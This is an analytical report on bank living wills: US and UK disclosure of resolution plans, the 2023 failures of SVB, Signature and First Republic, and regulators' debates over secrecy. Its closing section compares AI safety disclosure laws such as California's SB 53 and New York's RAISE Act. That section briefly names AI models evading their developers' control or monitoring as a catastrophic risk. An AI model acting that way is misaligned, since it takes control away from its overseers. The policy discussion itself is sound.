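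Wells Fargo's case gives some reason to think that the sanctions mattered more than publicity. Its three deficiencies had been public since April, and it still submitted an inadequate answer on two of them. It fixed both within months of the restrictions. But by then it had also had more time and a second letter explaining what was missing, so the restrictions may not be the only reason.

Banks care how the agencies' findings make them look. After the agencies found no deficiencies in its 2017 plan, Wells Fargo (2017) said it was "pleased". In 2026 Citigroup described the closure of its shortcoming as evidence that its long programme of internal repairs was working, Banking Dive reported. A bank that advertises a good finding presumably dislikes a bad one, which gives it some reason to prepare. But these public relations statements don't establish that a bank spent more money or changed its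 structure because its letter was public.

Publication had a clearer effect on what outsiders could find out. They could see that Wells Fargo had failed twice and why, that the agencies had split over Citigroup, and that American Express had passed despite serious doubts. None of this was in the banks' public sections when the agencies first posted them.

For most filers, though, the published letters contain very little about the individual bank. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists separate letters to 14 banks, including the eight American G-SIBs, and three template letters for the others. One template covers 53 foreign banks.

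## What did living wills contribute when banks failed in 2023?

Living wills contributed little when three large American banks failed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March and First Republic in May. The FDIC had not finished reviewing the latest plans from SVB and First Republic, and Signature had not yet filed one. The eight American G-SIBs survived, so 2023 did not test their section 165(d) plans. Credit Suisse, a Swiss G-SIB, also collapsed in March, but the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of putting it through resolution.

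### Which plans the banks had filed

None of the three American banks seems to have had a section 165(d) plan. All three had less than $250 billion in assets, the level at which Congress generally requires one. First Republic had no holding company, and its *CIDI Resolution Plan* (2022) states that it did not have to file a 165(d) plan. The banks came under the FDIC's separate rule for insured-bank plans, which assume that the FDIC takes over the bank. The table draws on the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

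| Bank | Closed | Assets at failure | Latest insured-bank plan | FDIC review of that plan | Time from first acute warning to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March 2023 | $209 billion | First plan, December 2022 | Unfinished | 1 day |
| Signature Bank | 12 March 2023 | $110 billion | None; the first was due in June 2023 | None | 2 days |
| First Republic | 1 May 2023 | $229 billion | Third plan, December 2022 | Unfinished | About 7 weeks |

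Early in 2023 the FDIC released the public sections of the 21 insured-bank plans due on 1 December 2022, so depositors at SVB and First Republic could have read their banks' sections before the failures.

The FDIC was partly responsible for the late filings. In November 2018 it suspended the filing requirement while it considered changes to the rule, and it did not lift the suspension for banks with at least $100 billion in assets until January 2021. The inspector general estimates that without the suspension, SVB and First Republic would have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The FDIC would then have had time to comment on the plans, and the banks could have improved them.

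### What SVB told the public

Silicon Valley Bank's *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022) has a 17-page public section. The bank describes its strategy in one sentence, which mentions selling the bank whole or in parts. It then says it believes the plan would allow an "efficient and orderly resolution" that preserves value and minimises disruption. The remaining pages mostly describe the bank's businesses, finances and management.

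A careful reader could have found some signs of weakness. SVB's business customers were mainly technology and life science companies, and many of its other clients invested in such companies, so bad news could spread quickly among them. Deposits of $191.4 billion made up nearly all its liabilities. SVB had $13.7 billion in cash, and it and its parent had about $14.7 billion in unused borrowing capacity, which together would have covered about 15% of deposits.

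SVB also had $126.4 billion in securities that it could sell or borrow against, but it had pledged only $0.8 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks that need cash. In a large run, it would have had to turn many more securities into cash quickly. The public section did not discuss how long this would take or what price the securities would fetch.

The most important omission was the share of SVB's deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, because uninsured depositors have the most reason to run. SVB noted that deposit levels could change with the "availability of insurance protection", but it did not disclose this share. JPMorgan's 2025 public section includes an estimate of its uninsured deposits.

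The figures were also old. SVB's plan described its position at the end of 2021, almost a year before the bank filed it. By the end of 2022, its deposits had fallen to about $175.4 billion, according to an internal FDIC memorandum. First Republic also used figures from the end of 2021, when the bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth $1.1 billion more than their book value. Interest rates rose sharply during 2022, which reduced the value of existing bonds, so this reassuring figure was out of date when the public first saw it.

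First Republic was no more cautious than SVB, describing its deposits as a "relatively stable" source of funding and its own failure as "highly unlikely".

### How SVB failed

The FDIC had expected much more time. Its typical timeline for the failure of a large regional bank included about six months of heightened monitoring and then up to 90 days to prepare the takeover. It had put SVB on its watch list in April 2022 but did not learn that the bank might fail until 9 March 2023, one day before the closure.

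California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March, and the FDIC moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank. FDIC chairman Gruenberg (2023) told the Treasury Secretary in *Silicon Valley Bank* that the agency's board had voted unanimously that Sunday to recommend a "systemic risk exception". When a bank's failure threatens the wider financial system, this exception lets the FDIC set aside its duty to resolve the bank in the cheapest way.

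The FDIC did not complete a sale that weekend and instead set up a bridge bank, which it ran itself. It moved all the deposits, including the uninsured ones, and nearly all the assets there. On 26 March, 16 days after the closure, First Citizens, another American bank, agreed to buy the deposits and loans.

In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, compares the bridge banks for SVB and Signature to a "melting ice cube" because they lost value as customers kept withdrawing deposits after the takeover. The FDIC also took on $273 billion that the two bridge banks and First Republic had borrowed from the Federal Reserve. Hill estimates that the penalty interest on these loans alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $1 billion.

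SVB had mentioned a sale of the whole bank in the public section of its plan, and the FDIC eventually sold most of it. But the sale followed a run, an emergency exception and more than two weeks of losses, so it did not preserve value or minimise disruption in the way SVB had predicted.

### Whether the FDIC used the confidential plan

The FDIC got little use out of SVB's confidential plan. One FDIC division prepares for large banks to fail, and another, the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, helps to run and sell them afterwards. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, the FDIC received the plan in December, but the second division got access to it only on 9 March, the day before the bank closed. Officials from that division told the inspector general that they therefore knew too little about the bank's staff, technology, operations and planned strategy, which made their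 first response harder.

The plan was also weak. FDIC officials had told GAO that it did not list possible buyers for the bank or its parts. It also lacked details on how the bank would communicate in a crisis, how much cash it would need and where the cash would come from. Another official told the inspector general that the plan "was not of the best quality". The FDIC later wrote that when it had to market SVB and Signature to buyers, it "lacked important resolution planning information".

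The FDIC restricted access to living wills after some were stolen in 2015. It isn't clear that the restrictions caused the delay in 2023, but the delay shows the opposite risk to theft, that the people who have to deal with a bank's failure may not have seen its plan.

The FDIC's own preparations were more useful. It had template documents for setting up bridge banks and a programme for finding executives to run them. It also quickly offered thousands of employees incentives to stay. But its instructions for large-bank failures still had 35 important gaps, and 28 of the 97 posts in the branch that prepared for such failures were vacant. A better plan from SVB would not have solved these problems.

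First Republic's resolution went more smoothly. The FDIC sold nearly the whole bank to JPMorgan on the day it closed, without a systemic risk exception. A more mature living will may have helped, since it was the bank's third and some staff of the resolutions division had seen it in advance. But the FDIC also had about seven weeks between the first large withdrawals and the failure, which it used to write its own plan for the resolution. The extra time could explain the smoother outcome even if the living will contributed nothing.

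First Republic had also predicted that its resolution would need no "extraordinary government support". This was only partly right. The government did not invoke the exception, but the bank had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve before it failed.

### Credit Suisse

In December 2022, three months before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Federal Reserve and FDIC publicly criticised the cash-flow forecasts and governance behind the resolution plan for its American operations. The agencies had judged whether those operations could fail in an orderly way, so their criticism was not a forecast of the collapse.

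Credit Suisse had issued bonds that the authorities could write down or turn into shares in a crisis, a process called bail-in. Some of the bondholders were American, and Hill reports that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law, warned at the time that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges. Hill argues that such legal doubts could call a whole single-point-of-entry strategy into question, because it depends on bondholders absorbing losses.

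UBS's takeover made the question moot. Hill does not claim that securities law caused the takeover, and the authorities also had to consider how markets would react to the first resolution of a G-SIB. But the problem he identifies with the Swiss parent's bonds was unrelated to the weaknesses the American agencies had published, and it would have remained even if the agencies had cleared the American plan.

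Readers should therefore be careful about what they infer from a published plan or a clean feedback letter. A public section gives the bank's own view of its plan, and a clean letter shows that the agencies found the plan adequate, but neither obliges the authorities to follow the plan in a crisis. SVB and First Republic both warned in their public sections that their plans did not bind regulators. Neither bank had received feedback on its latest plan, so we still don't know how well a plan that had passed a full review would work.

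### The 2024 rule and its reversal

The FDIC first responded to the failures by proposing to require more in resolution plans. Under its August 2023 proposal, banks with at least $100 billion in assets would base their insured-bank plans on a bridge bank. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) linked the proposal to public criticism of the sale of First Republic to JPMorgan. Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, thought the FDIC was preparing for the wrong outcome. He argued that a quick sale of the whole bank is almost always best, citing First Republic as an example.

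The final rule of July 2024 made a bridge bank the default strategy. It also required banks to test whether they could do what a resolution would require, such as keeping critical services running and filling a "virtual data room", an online collection of documents for possible buyers. Most banks had to file a full submission every three years and a shorter supplement in the years between, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2024). The rule kept the plans divided into public and confidential sections.

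The FDIC applied the 2024 rule in full for less than a year. In April 2025 Hill, by then acting chairman, said the agency had drawn the "wrong lessons" from 2023, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*. Later that month the FDIC waived several requirements for plans due from July, but kept the data-room requirement. Banks no longer had to build their plans around a bridge bank or analyse a hypothetical failure at length, and the FDIC would no longer judge whether a plan was credible. Hill had objected in 2024 that such judgments were too subjective and reduced a bank's readiness to a "crude and binary" verdict.

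The public sections were of some use to outsiders. The lawyers Wellman, Bloomfield and Stoker used them in *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ* to find out which strategies banks had chosen. Many of the larger banks that disclosed a strategy had relied on a bridge bank, so the lawyers concluded that these banks would have to reconsider that strategy.

In December 2025 the FDIC announced that it would propose making the waivers permanent and would also remove requirements of "relatively low value", according to Reg Report's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025).

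### Hill's case for data over narrative

Hill made his argument again in a speech on 9 June 2026, saying he was "skeptical of the value" of making banks write long accounts of resolution strategies and imagined failures (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He would rather banks be able to give the FDIC accurate information quickly. Banks that showed they could provide fast access to their data and internal systems could pay lower deposit insurance fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026).

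In his 2025 speech, he had given the example of a list of key employees. The FDIC needs to know whom to contact when a bank fails, but a list in a plan soon goes out of date, so it is more useful if the bank can produce a current one on the day. Possible buyers had also told the FDIC that they wanted recent liquidity figures and internal risk reports. Buyers who know less about a bank offer less for it, and the insurance fund covers the difference.

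SVB's failure supports much of this. Its public figures were more than a year old when it failed, and its confidential plan lacked information that would have helped the FDIC find a buyer. But fast data access would not guarantee a weekend sale. The same buyers told the FDIC that bidding at short notice is very hard, and with SVB the FDIC had one day. Officials also struggled to understand how SVB was connected to its parent company, which is easier to learn from a written explanation beforehand than from a data room during a run.

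### The June 2026 proposal

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a rule. It would remove more than half of the plans' required content and rename them "resolution submissions", according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Cleary Gottlieb explains that banks would mainly provide operational information about their structure and infrastructure, and would no longer have to focus on strategy. All covered banks would file every three years, without the supplements in between.

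The proposal would also abolish the public section, as National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* confirms. Banks the size of SVB and First Republic generally file no section 165(d) plan, so the public would no longer see any part of their preparations for failure. SVB's 17 public pages were a poor guide to its risks, but they let outsiders compare its claims with what happened.

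The rule was still a proposal in late July, according to the law firm Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). The FDIC accepted comments until 31 August 2026, and the first submissions would be due at least 270 days after a final rule took effect, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026). Even if the rule had taken effect the day after comments closed, no bank would have to file under it before late May 2027. The FDIC has excused banks from the filings due in October under the current rule.

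## Should more of the process be public, or less?

On 25 June 2026, Gould voted for the FDIC board's proposal to abolish the public section of insured-bank plans. At the same meeting, he said that bank regulators, including his own agency, had kept too much secret for too long (Gould 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). These positions are compatible because the proposal concerns documents that banks write, while his criticism was about what regulators do. Arguments about disclosure usually apply much more to one of these than to the other.

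### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

The Bank of England, which would manage the failure of a large British bank, publishes its findings on banks' preparations. Its *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022) gives two main reasons. Publication helps investors and trading partners better judge what they would lose if a bank failed, and it gives banks more incentive to keep improving.

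There is little evidence that investors use the information. GAO found that hardly any investors asked about American living wills, and bank shares rose on the day five plans failed. MNI's *BoE Resolvability* (2024), a market commentary on a later round of British findings, predicted no immediate effect on spreads, the extra interest banks pay on their bonds.

Investors may also be right to ignore a plan that the authorities might not follow. Gould quotes the Swiss finance minister at the time of Credit Suisse's collapse as saying that winding up such a bank according to plan was legally possible but would do considerable economic damage. A lender who had used the plan to estimate its losses would have used the wrong scenario. The lender could still have learned something from the American agencies' finding that the bank forecast its cash flows badly, since those forecasts matter under any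 strategy.

Outsiders can also use published findings to press regulators to act. On the day of the 2016 announcement, the advocacy group Public Citizen called for major divestitures and ideally a complete break-up of the five banks. Naylor (2016), in *Federal Regulators Publicly Acknowledge That Five Big Banks Fail Credibility Test*, argued that firms like JPMorgan specialise in reorganising large businesses, so if they could not explain how to dispose of their own, the task must be impossible. Public Citizen had already proposed shareholder resolutions at JPMorgan and Citigroup asking for a study of whether to break them up, and Naylor thought the findings supported its case.

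Four of the five banks satisfied the agencies eight months later, which is evidence against Naylor's conclusion unless the agencies were too easily satisfied. But even without having seen a confidential plan, Naylor could cite the agencies' judgment and ask why they had not gone further.

Gould wants regulators to do less and to face more scrutiny. He thinks they can use confidentiality to hide changes in supervisory policy. In January 2026 he complained that the inquiries into the 2023 failures had not given the public a clear view of how the three banks were resolved. In June he supported the FDIC's proposal to let banks share confidential supervisory information for business purposes without the agency's approval. Banks would probably share good findings more readily than bad ones, so such sharing is a poor substitute for publication by the regulator. Gould wanted the final rule to also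 allow disclosure for accountability.

Banks can also learn from disclosure what standard they have to meet. GAO criticised the agencies for keeping their criteria secret, and Gould objects that they failed the 2015 plans on "expectations never before publicly articulated". The public had not seen the expectations, but the banks had received private letters in August 2014 and clarifications in February 2015. The eight banks generally followed the guidance the agencies published in April 2016, and none had a deficiency in 2017.

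A bank that knows the standard may simply write what the regulator wants to read. Gould describes living wills as the product of "an extensive compliance exercise" and doubts that the managers of a failing bank could use them. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) describes a partial solution. In late 2023, the Bank of England gave each large bank 24 hours to forecast its liquidity over 180 days, assuming that it failed on day 90. On another date, it repeated the exercise with the failure on day 65. A bank can know that it needs to make such forecasts quickly and still be unable to prepare the answer in advance.

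### What disclosure could damage

Bad news about a bank could start a run. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, similarly warned that revealing how much extra capital supervisors privately tell individual banks to hold could have "adverse impacts to capital markets".

Regulators have published weaknesses at large banks several times without an obvious run, including at the five American banks in 2016. But those banks were healthy, so we can infer little from them about a bank that is already losing deposits. Credit Suisse collapsed three months after the American agencies published criticism of its plan, though the timing alone doesn't show that publication contributed. A regulator could delay publication for a bank in trouble, but if every other bank's letter appeared on schedule, investors might take the missing one as a warning.

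Keeping findings confidential also carries a risk, because listed companies generally have to disclose information that would move their share price. AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe's capital markets, warned that a communication from British regulators about a bank's preparations could trigger this duty, and suggested an exemption. AFME was urging caution about the British scheme, but its point also counts against private letters. A bank that privately receives a bad enough finding may have to announce it anyway, possibly at a worse moment and without the regulator's explanation.

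The Bank of England has left banks' legal duty to disclose in place. Smith (2026), who heads its resolution directorate, wrote to banks in *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment*. She asked them to warn the Bank of England before they disclose anything related to the letter, but not to delay any disclosure that the law requires immediately.

Publishing whole plans would expose trade secrets and could weaken a bank's position in a crisis. A buyer who knew that the bank had to sell a business within weeks could wait and offer less. Trading partners who knew how little cash the parent would have when it filed for bankruptcy could pull out beforehand.

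The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, asked whether it should write guidance on disclosure. Respondents raised related concerns about protecting commercially sensitive information and preserving flexibility, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Feedback to Resolution Planning Disclosures Consultation*. The Board decided not to develop further guidance at that stage.

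These are good reasons to withhold prices, triggers and deadlines, but weaker reasons to withhold the general method. Some respondents suggested that regulators publish simple descriptions of how they would handle a failure, including decision trees. The Bank of England already publishes an illustrative timeline and an operational guide to bail-in. Possible buyers of a failed bank also need information, but the FDIC can give it to them in a virtual data room without publishing the plan.

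A confidential plan can still leak, as the theft case at the FDIC showed. Gould points to a more recent breach of bank data at his own agency and argues that regulators should explain how they will use and protect sensitive information when they ask for it.

The last worry is that banks will be less frank if the public can read what they write. The American agencies predicted this in 2011, and the language of the public sections gives it some support. First Republic called its own failure "highly unlikely" five months before it failed. We don't know whether its confidential section was franker.

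British banks have continued to identify weaknesses in their own preparations, even though they know the regulator will publish its findings. The Bank of England reported in 2024 that banks with more ambitious internal checks were generally better at finding improvements. This is evidence that banks can stay frank when the regulator publishes its findings. But their full reports remain confidential, so we don't know what they would do if the reports themselves became public.

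### Gould's objection to how the standard is made

In May 2026 the agencies cleared the plans of all eight American G-SIBs, and Gould abstained from the FDIC's vote on the feedback letters. Gould (2026) acknowledged that the letters were "relatively benign" and contained no new shortcomings, but objected to the process behind them, which he called "seriously flawed and, in my opinion, extralegal".

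His argument starts from American administrative law, under which an agency that wants to bind companies should generally propose a rule, take public comments and then issue it. Guidance is supposed to be advice, and the banking agencies' own rules bar them from using it to create binding requirements. In April 2016, the same day they failed five banks' plans, the agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans without first asking for comments. They told the banks to "satisfactorily address" it, under threat of sanctions. The agencies asked for comments on largely the same guidance in 2018, after the banks had followed it.

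Gould says that four measures of capital and liquidity first appeared in this guidance and the related letters. One of them, RLAP, is the method the agencies gave JPMorgan in 2016 for adding up its subsidiaries' liquidity shortfalls. Banks once hired Gould to validate models of this kind, and he thinks they depend heavily on assumptions and are less rigorous than other financial models. Yet these models can limit what a bank does while it is healthy and help determine when it files for bankruptcy.

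Gould thinks the agencies are still adding requirements this way. In their 2024 letters, they told the eight G-SIBs to develop an "assurance framework", a system for checking that their preparations work, with at least five specified elements. In 2026 they discussed how the banks had complied, as well as "contingency strategies" for keeping critical operations going if a bank had much less money in bankruptcy than it needed. Gould thinks regulators should stop trying to eliminate the risk that a failure departs from the plan, because it almost certainly will.

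The agencies have a reasonable defence for many of their demands. Congress told them to judge whether each plan is credible and to notify a bank of its plan's deficiencies, and they can hardly do that without describing what an adequate plan would contain. This justifies telling JPMorgan what was wrong with its liquidity model. The defence is less convincing for the assurance framework, because the agencies told all eight banks to adopt the same elements, which looks much more like a rule.

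*Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* did not address the legal question. Hill wrote on the day of the announcement that the FDIC expected to discuss changes to the section 165(d) process with the Federal Reserve, and that it aimed to drop or modify requirements whose benefits do not justify their burdens. This may give Gould some of what he wants, but his legal objection would apply even to a useful requirement with a light burden if the agencies imposed it without consultation. *Differences emerge between US banking regulators over FDIC resolution plan* (Roland, 2026) reports that Hill and Gould also differed the following month over the FDIC's proposal for insured-bank plans.

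Gould's objection is not an argument for secrecy. Outsiders can check his account only because the agencies publish the letters, which he would see anyway as a member of the FDIC's board. But publication may add to the problem he describes, because a bank that reads criticism of a competitor has reason to treat it as a requirement. He proposes that the agencies rescind the effectively binding guidance or put it through proper rulemaking, and that banks file only every five to ten years. The public would then have more say in the standard, although it would see fewer plans.

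### How Britain does it

In Britain, the Bank of England writes the resolution plan for each bank. Under the Resolvability Assessment Framework, banks have to show that they could carry out their part. The largest banks assess their own preparations, send a full report to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm), and publish a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its findings on each one.

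The industry resisted parts of this design. UK Finance's *Responding to the Resolvability Assessment Framework proposals* argued that the Bank of England should publish findings only for the industry as a whole. In *Resolvability Assessment Framework* (2019), the Building Societies Association doubted that disclosure was desirable or certain to achieve its aims. The Bank of England still published findings on named banks.

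The Bank of England grades each bank on three outcomes: having adequate financial resources, continuing to do business during the restructuring, and coordinating and communicating effectively. It can report three kinds of problem: a "deficiency", which is likely to impede its strategy for resolving the bank; a "shortcoming", which may impede it; and a less serious "area for further enhancement", where the bank needs to do more work. It found no deficiencies in the first two rounds.

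| Bank | Main findings, June 2022 | Main findings, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Shortcomings in liquidity analysis, restructuring plans, and records of its less critical links to payment and clearing systems | No shortcomings; more work needed on liquidity forecasts and valuations |
| Lloyds | Shortcoming in liquidity analysis | No shortcomings; more work needed on valuations |
| Standard Chartered | Shortcomings in liquidity analysis, valuations and restructuring plans | Shortcoming in restructuring plans; more work needed on valuations |
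| Barclays | More work needed on checking its valuations and restructuring plans | The same two issues, and some service contracts |
| Virgin Money UK | More work needed on liquidity analysis, valuations, restructuring plans and crisis management | More work needed on restructuring plans |
| NatWest | More work needed on checking its liquidity forecasts and on records of critical services | No material issues |
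| Nationwide | More work needed on liquidity analysis | No material issues |
| Santander UK | No material issues | No material issues |

Of the seven shortcomings found in 2022, only Standard Chartered's in restructuring remained in 2024, and the Bank of England credited the framework with giving banks an incentive to improve. As in the United States, the regulator also has legal powers over the banks, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from publicity. Barclays had still not fully dealt with two lesser issues after two years of public criticism.

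The exercise was meant to run every two years, but the rounds are becoming less frequent. Banks' reports for the third round were due on 2 October 2026, and Smith expects to publish the findings in June 2027, alongside the banks' summaries. The fourth round will probably not happen before 2029–30. Fewer banks will have to take part, because the PRA's *Amendments to Resolution Assessment threshold and Recovery Plans review frequency* (2026) raised the threshold on 1 April from £50 billion to £100 billion of retail deposits. Virgin Money UK, with total assets of £92 billion in 2023, would have been below the new threshold on its own.

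The British system publishes some things that have no close American equivalent. The Bank of England names the strategy it would prefer to use for each bank, whereas an American public section gives the bank's own strategy, which the authorities need not follow. Britain also publishes the bank's summary and the regulator's findings together. In the latest American round, the regulators' verdicts on the G-SIBs came about nine months after the public sections. Britain also has a public label for milder criticism, while in the United States such criticism can appear in a letter without a label, as it did for American Express.

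The Bank of England also publishes its main tests in advance. Smith's letter, published on 3 February according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes letter to CFOs on firms' preparations* (2026), describes the tasks for the third round. For example, banks will have 48 hours to produce data on the debts that the authorities might write down, and two weeks to list and rank their restructuring options. The Bank of England will then choose one or more difficult options and give each bank four weeks to write a detailed plan for carrying them out. By contrast, Gould complained that the American letters of May 2026 did not define what the agencies would focus on in 2027.

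But the best American letters are more informative about the individual bank. British findings are usually a paragraph or two per outcome, and would not have revealed a problem as specific as JPMorgan's reliance on cash at a foreign branch. The Bank of England also assesses whether banks can forecast their liquidity needs in a failure, but not whether they hold enough liquidity to meet them. It gives no overall pass or fail, and it warns readers not to compare banks directly.

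### Filing, standard and verdict

A regulator must decide separately how much to publish of the filing (what the bank submits), the standard (what the regulator expects) and the verdict (what the regulator concludes about that bank). The American and British systems have combined these decisions differently.

| What the public can see | American section 165(d) plans, 2012–2014 | American section 165(d) plans since 2016 | British assessments |
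|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | A public section | A public section, more detailed for the largest banks | The bank's summary of its own report |
| Standard | The rule and general guidance, but not the criteria for judging plans | A framework and guidance, though some new expectations first appear in letters | Policies, definitions of the grades, and the main tests for the next round |
| Verdict | Failings that many banks shared | Feedback letters, with some passages removed | Findings on each bank |

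Most arguments for secrecy apply to the filing. It contains the trade secrets, the triggers and the list of businesses for sale, and a bank might write it less frankly for a public audience. A public summary avoids most of these risks, but it is weak evidence that the bank is prepared, because the bank chooses much of what goes into it.

The standard is the easiest of the three to publish because it doesn't have to contain any bank's secrets. Regulators can limit rehearsed answers by withholding the exact scenario or date, as the Bank of England does. But publishing the standard doesn't settle Gould's objection unless banks and the public can comment before it takes effect.

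Deciding whether to publish the regulator's verdict is harder. Publication gives outsiders the regulator's view of material they cannot see, and lets them notice when the regulator is lenient or inconsistent. But the verdict is also the document most likely to frighten depositors. Redaction can protect details such as the name of a vulnerable branch, but it cannot hide the fact that a bank has failed its review.

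The FDIC has already stopped judging whether insured banks' plans are credible. If it also abolishes the plans' public section, outsiders will be able to find out what banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size must submit, but not what any of them submitted or whether the FDIC thought it was good enough.

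## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what do authorities see in confidence?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028, and a voluntary European code contains much of the same content. The regimes differ more in what developers show authorities than in what they publish. Under the European code, the regulator receives a full report on each of the most advanced models. The states receive mostly summaries and redacted copies, and in Illinois a private auditor will see more than the state normally does.

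### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a given threshold. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards before it releases one that can. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European code. The sample includes a process for identifying and analysing risks, and placeholders for the developer's own text. METR cautions that the sample does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework.

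A system card, also called a model card, accompanies the release of a particular model and usually describes the model and its safety tests. The state laws require a "transparency report" when a developer releases a model, and the developer may include this report in the system card.

A risk report assesses how much danger a developer's models pose, given what they can do and the safeguards around them. It can cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues Risk Reports under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish a full report of this kind.

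### Which developers the state laws cover

The three states define their main terms almost identically. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

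A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three kinds of incident:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
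- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Other frontier developers publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a very capable model without publishing any assessment of its risks.

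### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish its framework on its website and to follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

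When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report must also state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its framework.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed information for five years. For example, a developer that withheld its test questions about biological weapons could write that it had removed test questions to protect public safety.

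No authority has to approve a redaction, and the developer does not have to send anyone the unredacted version. SB 53 also gives no state office a specific right to inspect the complete text. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit over a violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

A developer has to explain its redactions, but not the absence of details it never included. The transparency report only has to include "summaries" of the assessments, and the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. If the developer describes a test in general terms, readers see no redaction and get no explanation. Banks have similar freedom in their public sections. The duty to explain redactions is still useful, but it works best for documents that are already detailed.

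### Risks inside the company

A developer may use a model in its own research long before releasing it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only on release, and giving outsiders the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as a release. If a model never leaves the company, the public sees only the framework's description of the developer's general approach to internal risks.

A large AI developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law because, according to the California Legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed.

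The legislature had considered making more of this public. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Confidentiality is easier to defend for an unreleased model than for a released one. A description of how the model evaded its developer's monitoring could help someone exploit the same weakness, and outsiders do not yet have to decide whether to use the model. But the developer writes the summary that the office receives, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the underlying assessment. If the summary leaves out an important failure, the office may have no way to notice.

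The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are confidential too. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report for the legislature and governor that combines incident information and omits developers' names. Few companies train models of this size, so the office may have to leave out many details to prevent readers from identifying the developers.

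SB 53 does not require any authority to judge whether a framework is adequate. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. A developer is therefore less likely to break the law if it promises little in its framework.

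### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is much closer to California's law than the original was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the original would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report of the audit.

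The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original provisions and contains neither requirement, so the state has given up an explicit right to see the full documents. Its redaction clause is the same as California's, including the requirement that developers keep what they redact for five years.

New York and California require frameworks and transparency reports on the same subjects, but their wording differs, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the requirements as identical. The New York Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. This difference might help New York challenge a framework that is too vague.

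A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It will receive confidential summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, or on another schedule it accepts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The office may share these reports and summaries with other government bodies.

The office can also write rules. Under the New York State Senate text, it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office. This could restore some of the access that the amendment removed, though the text does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies.

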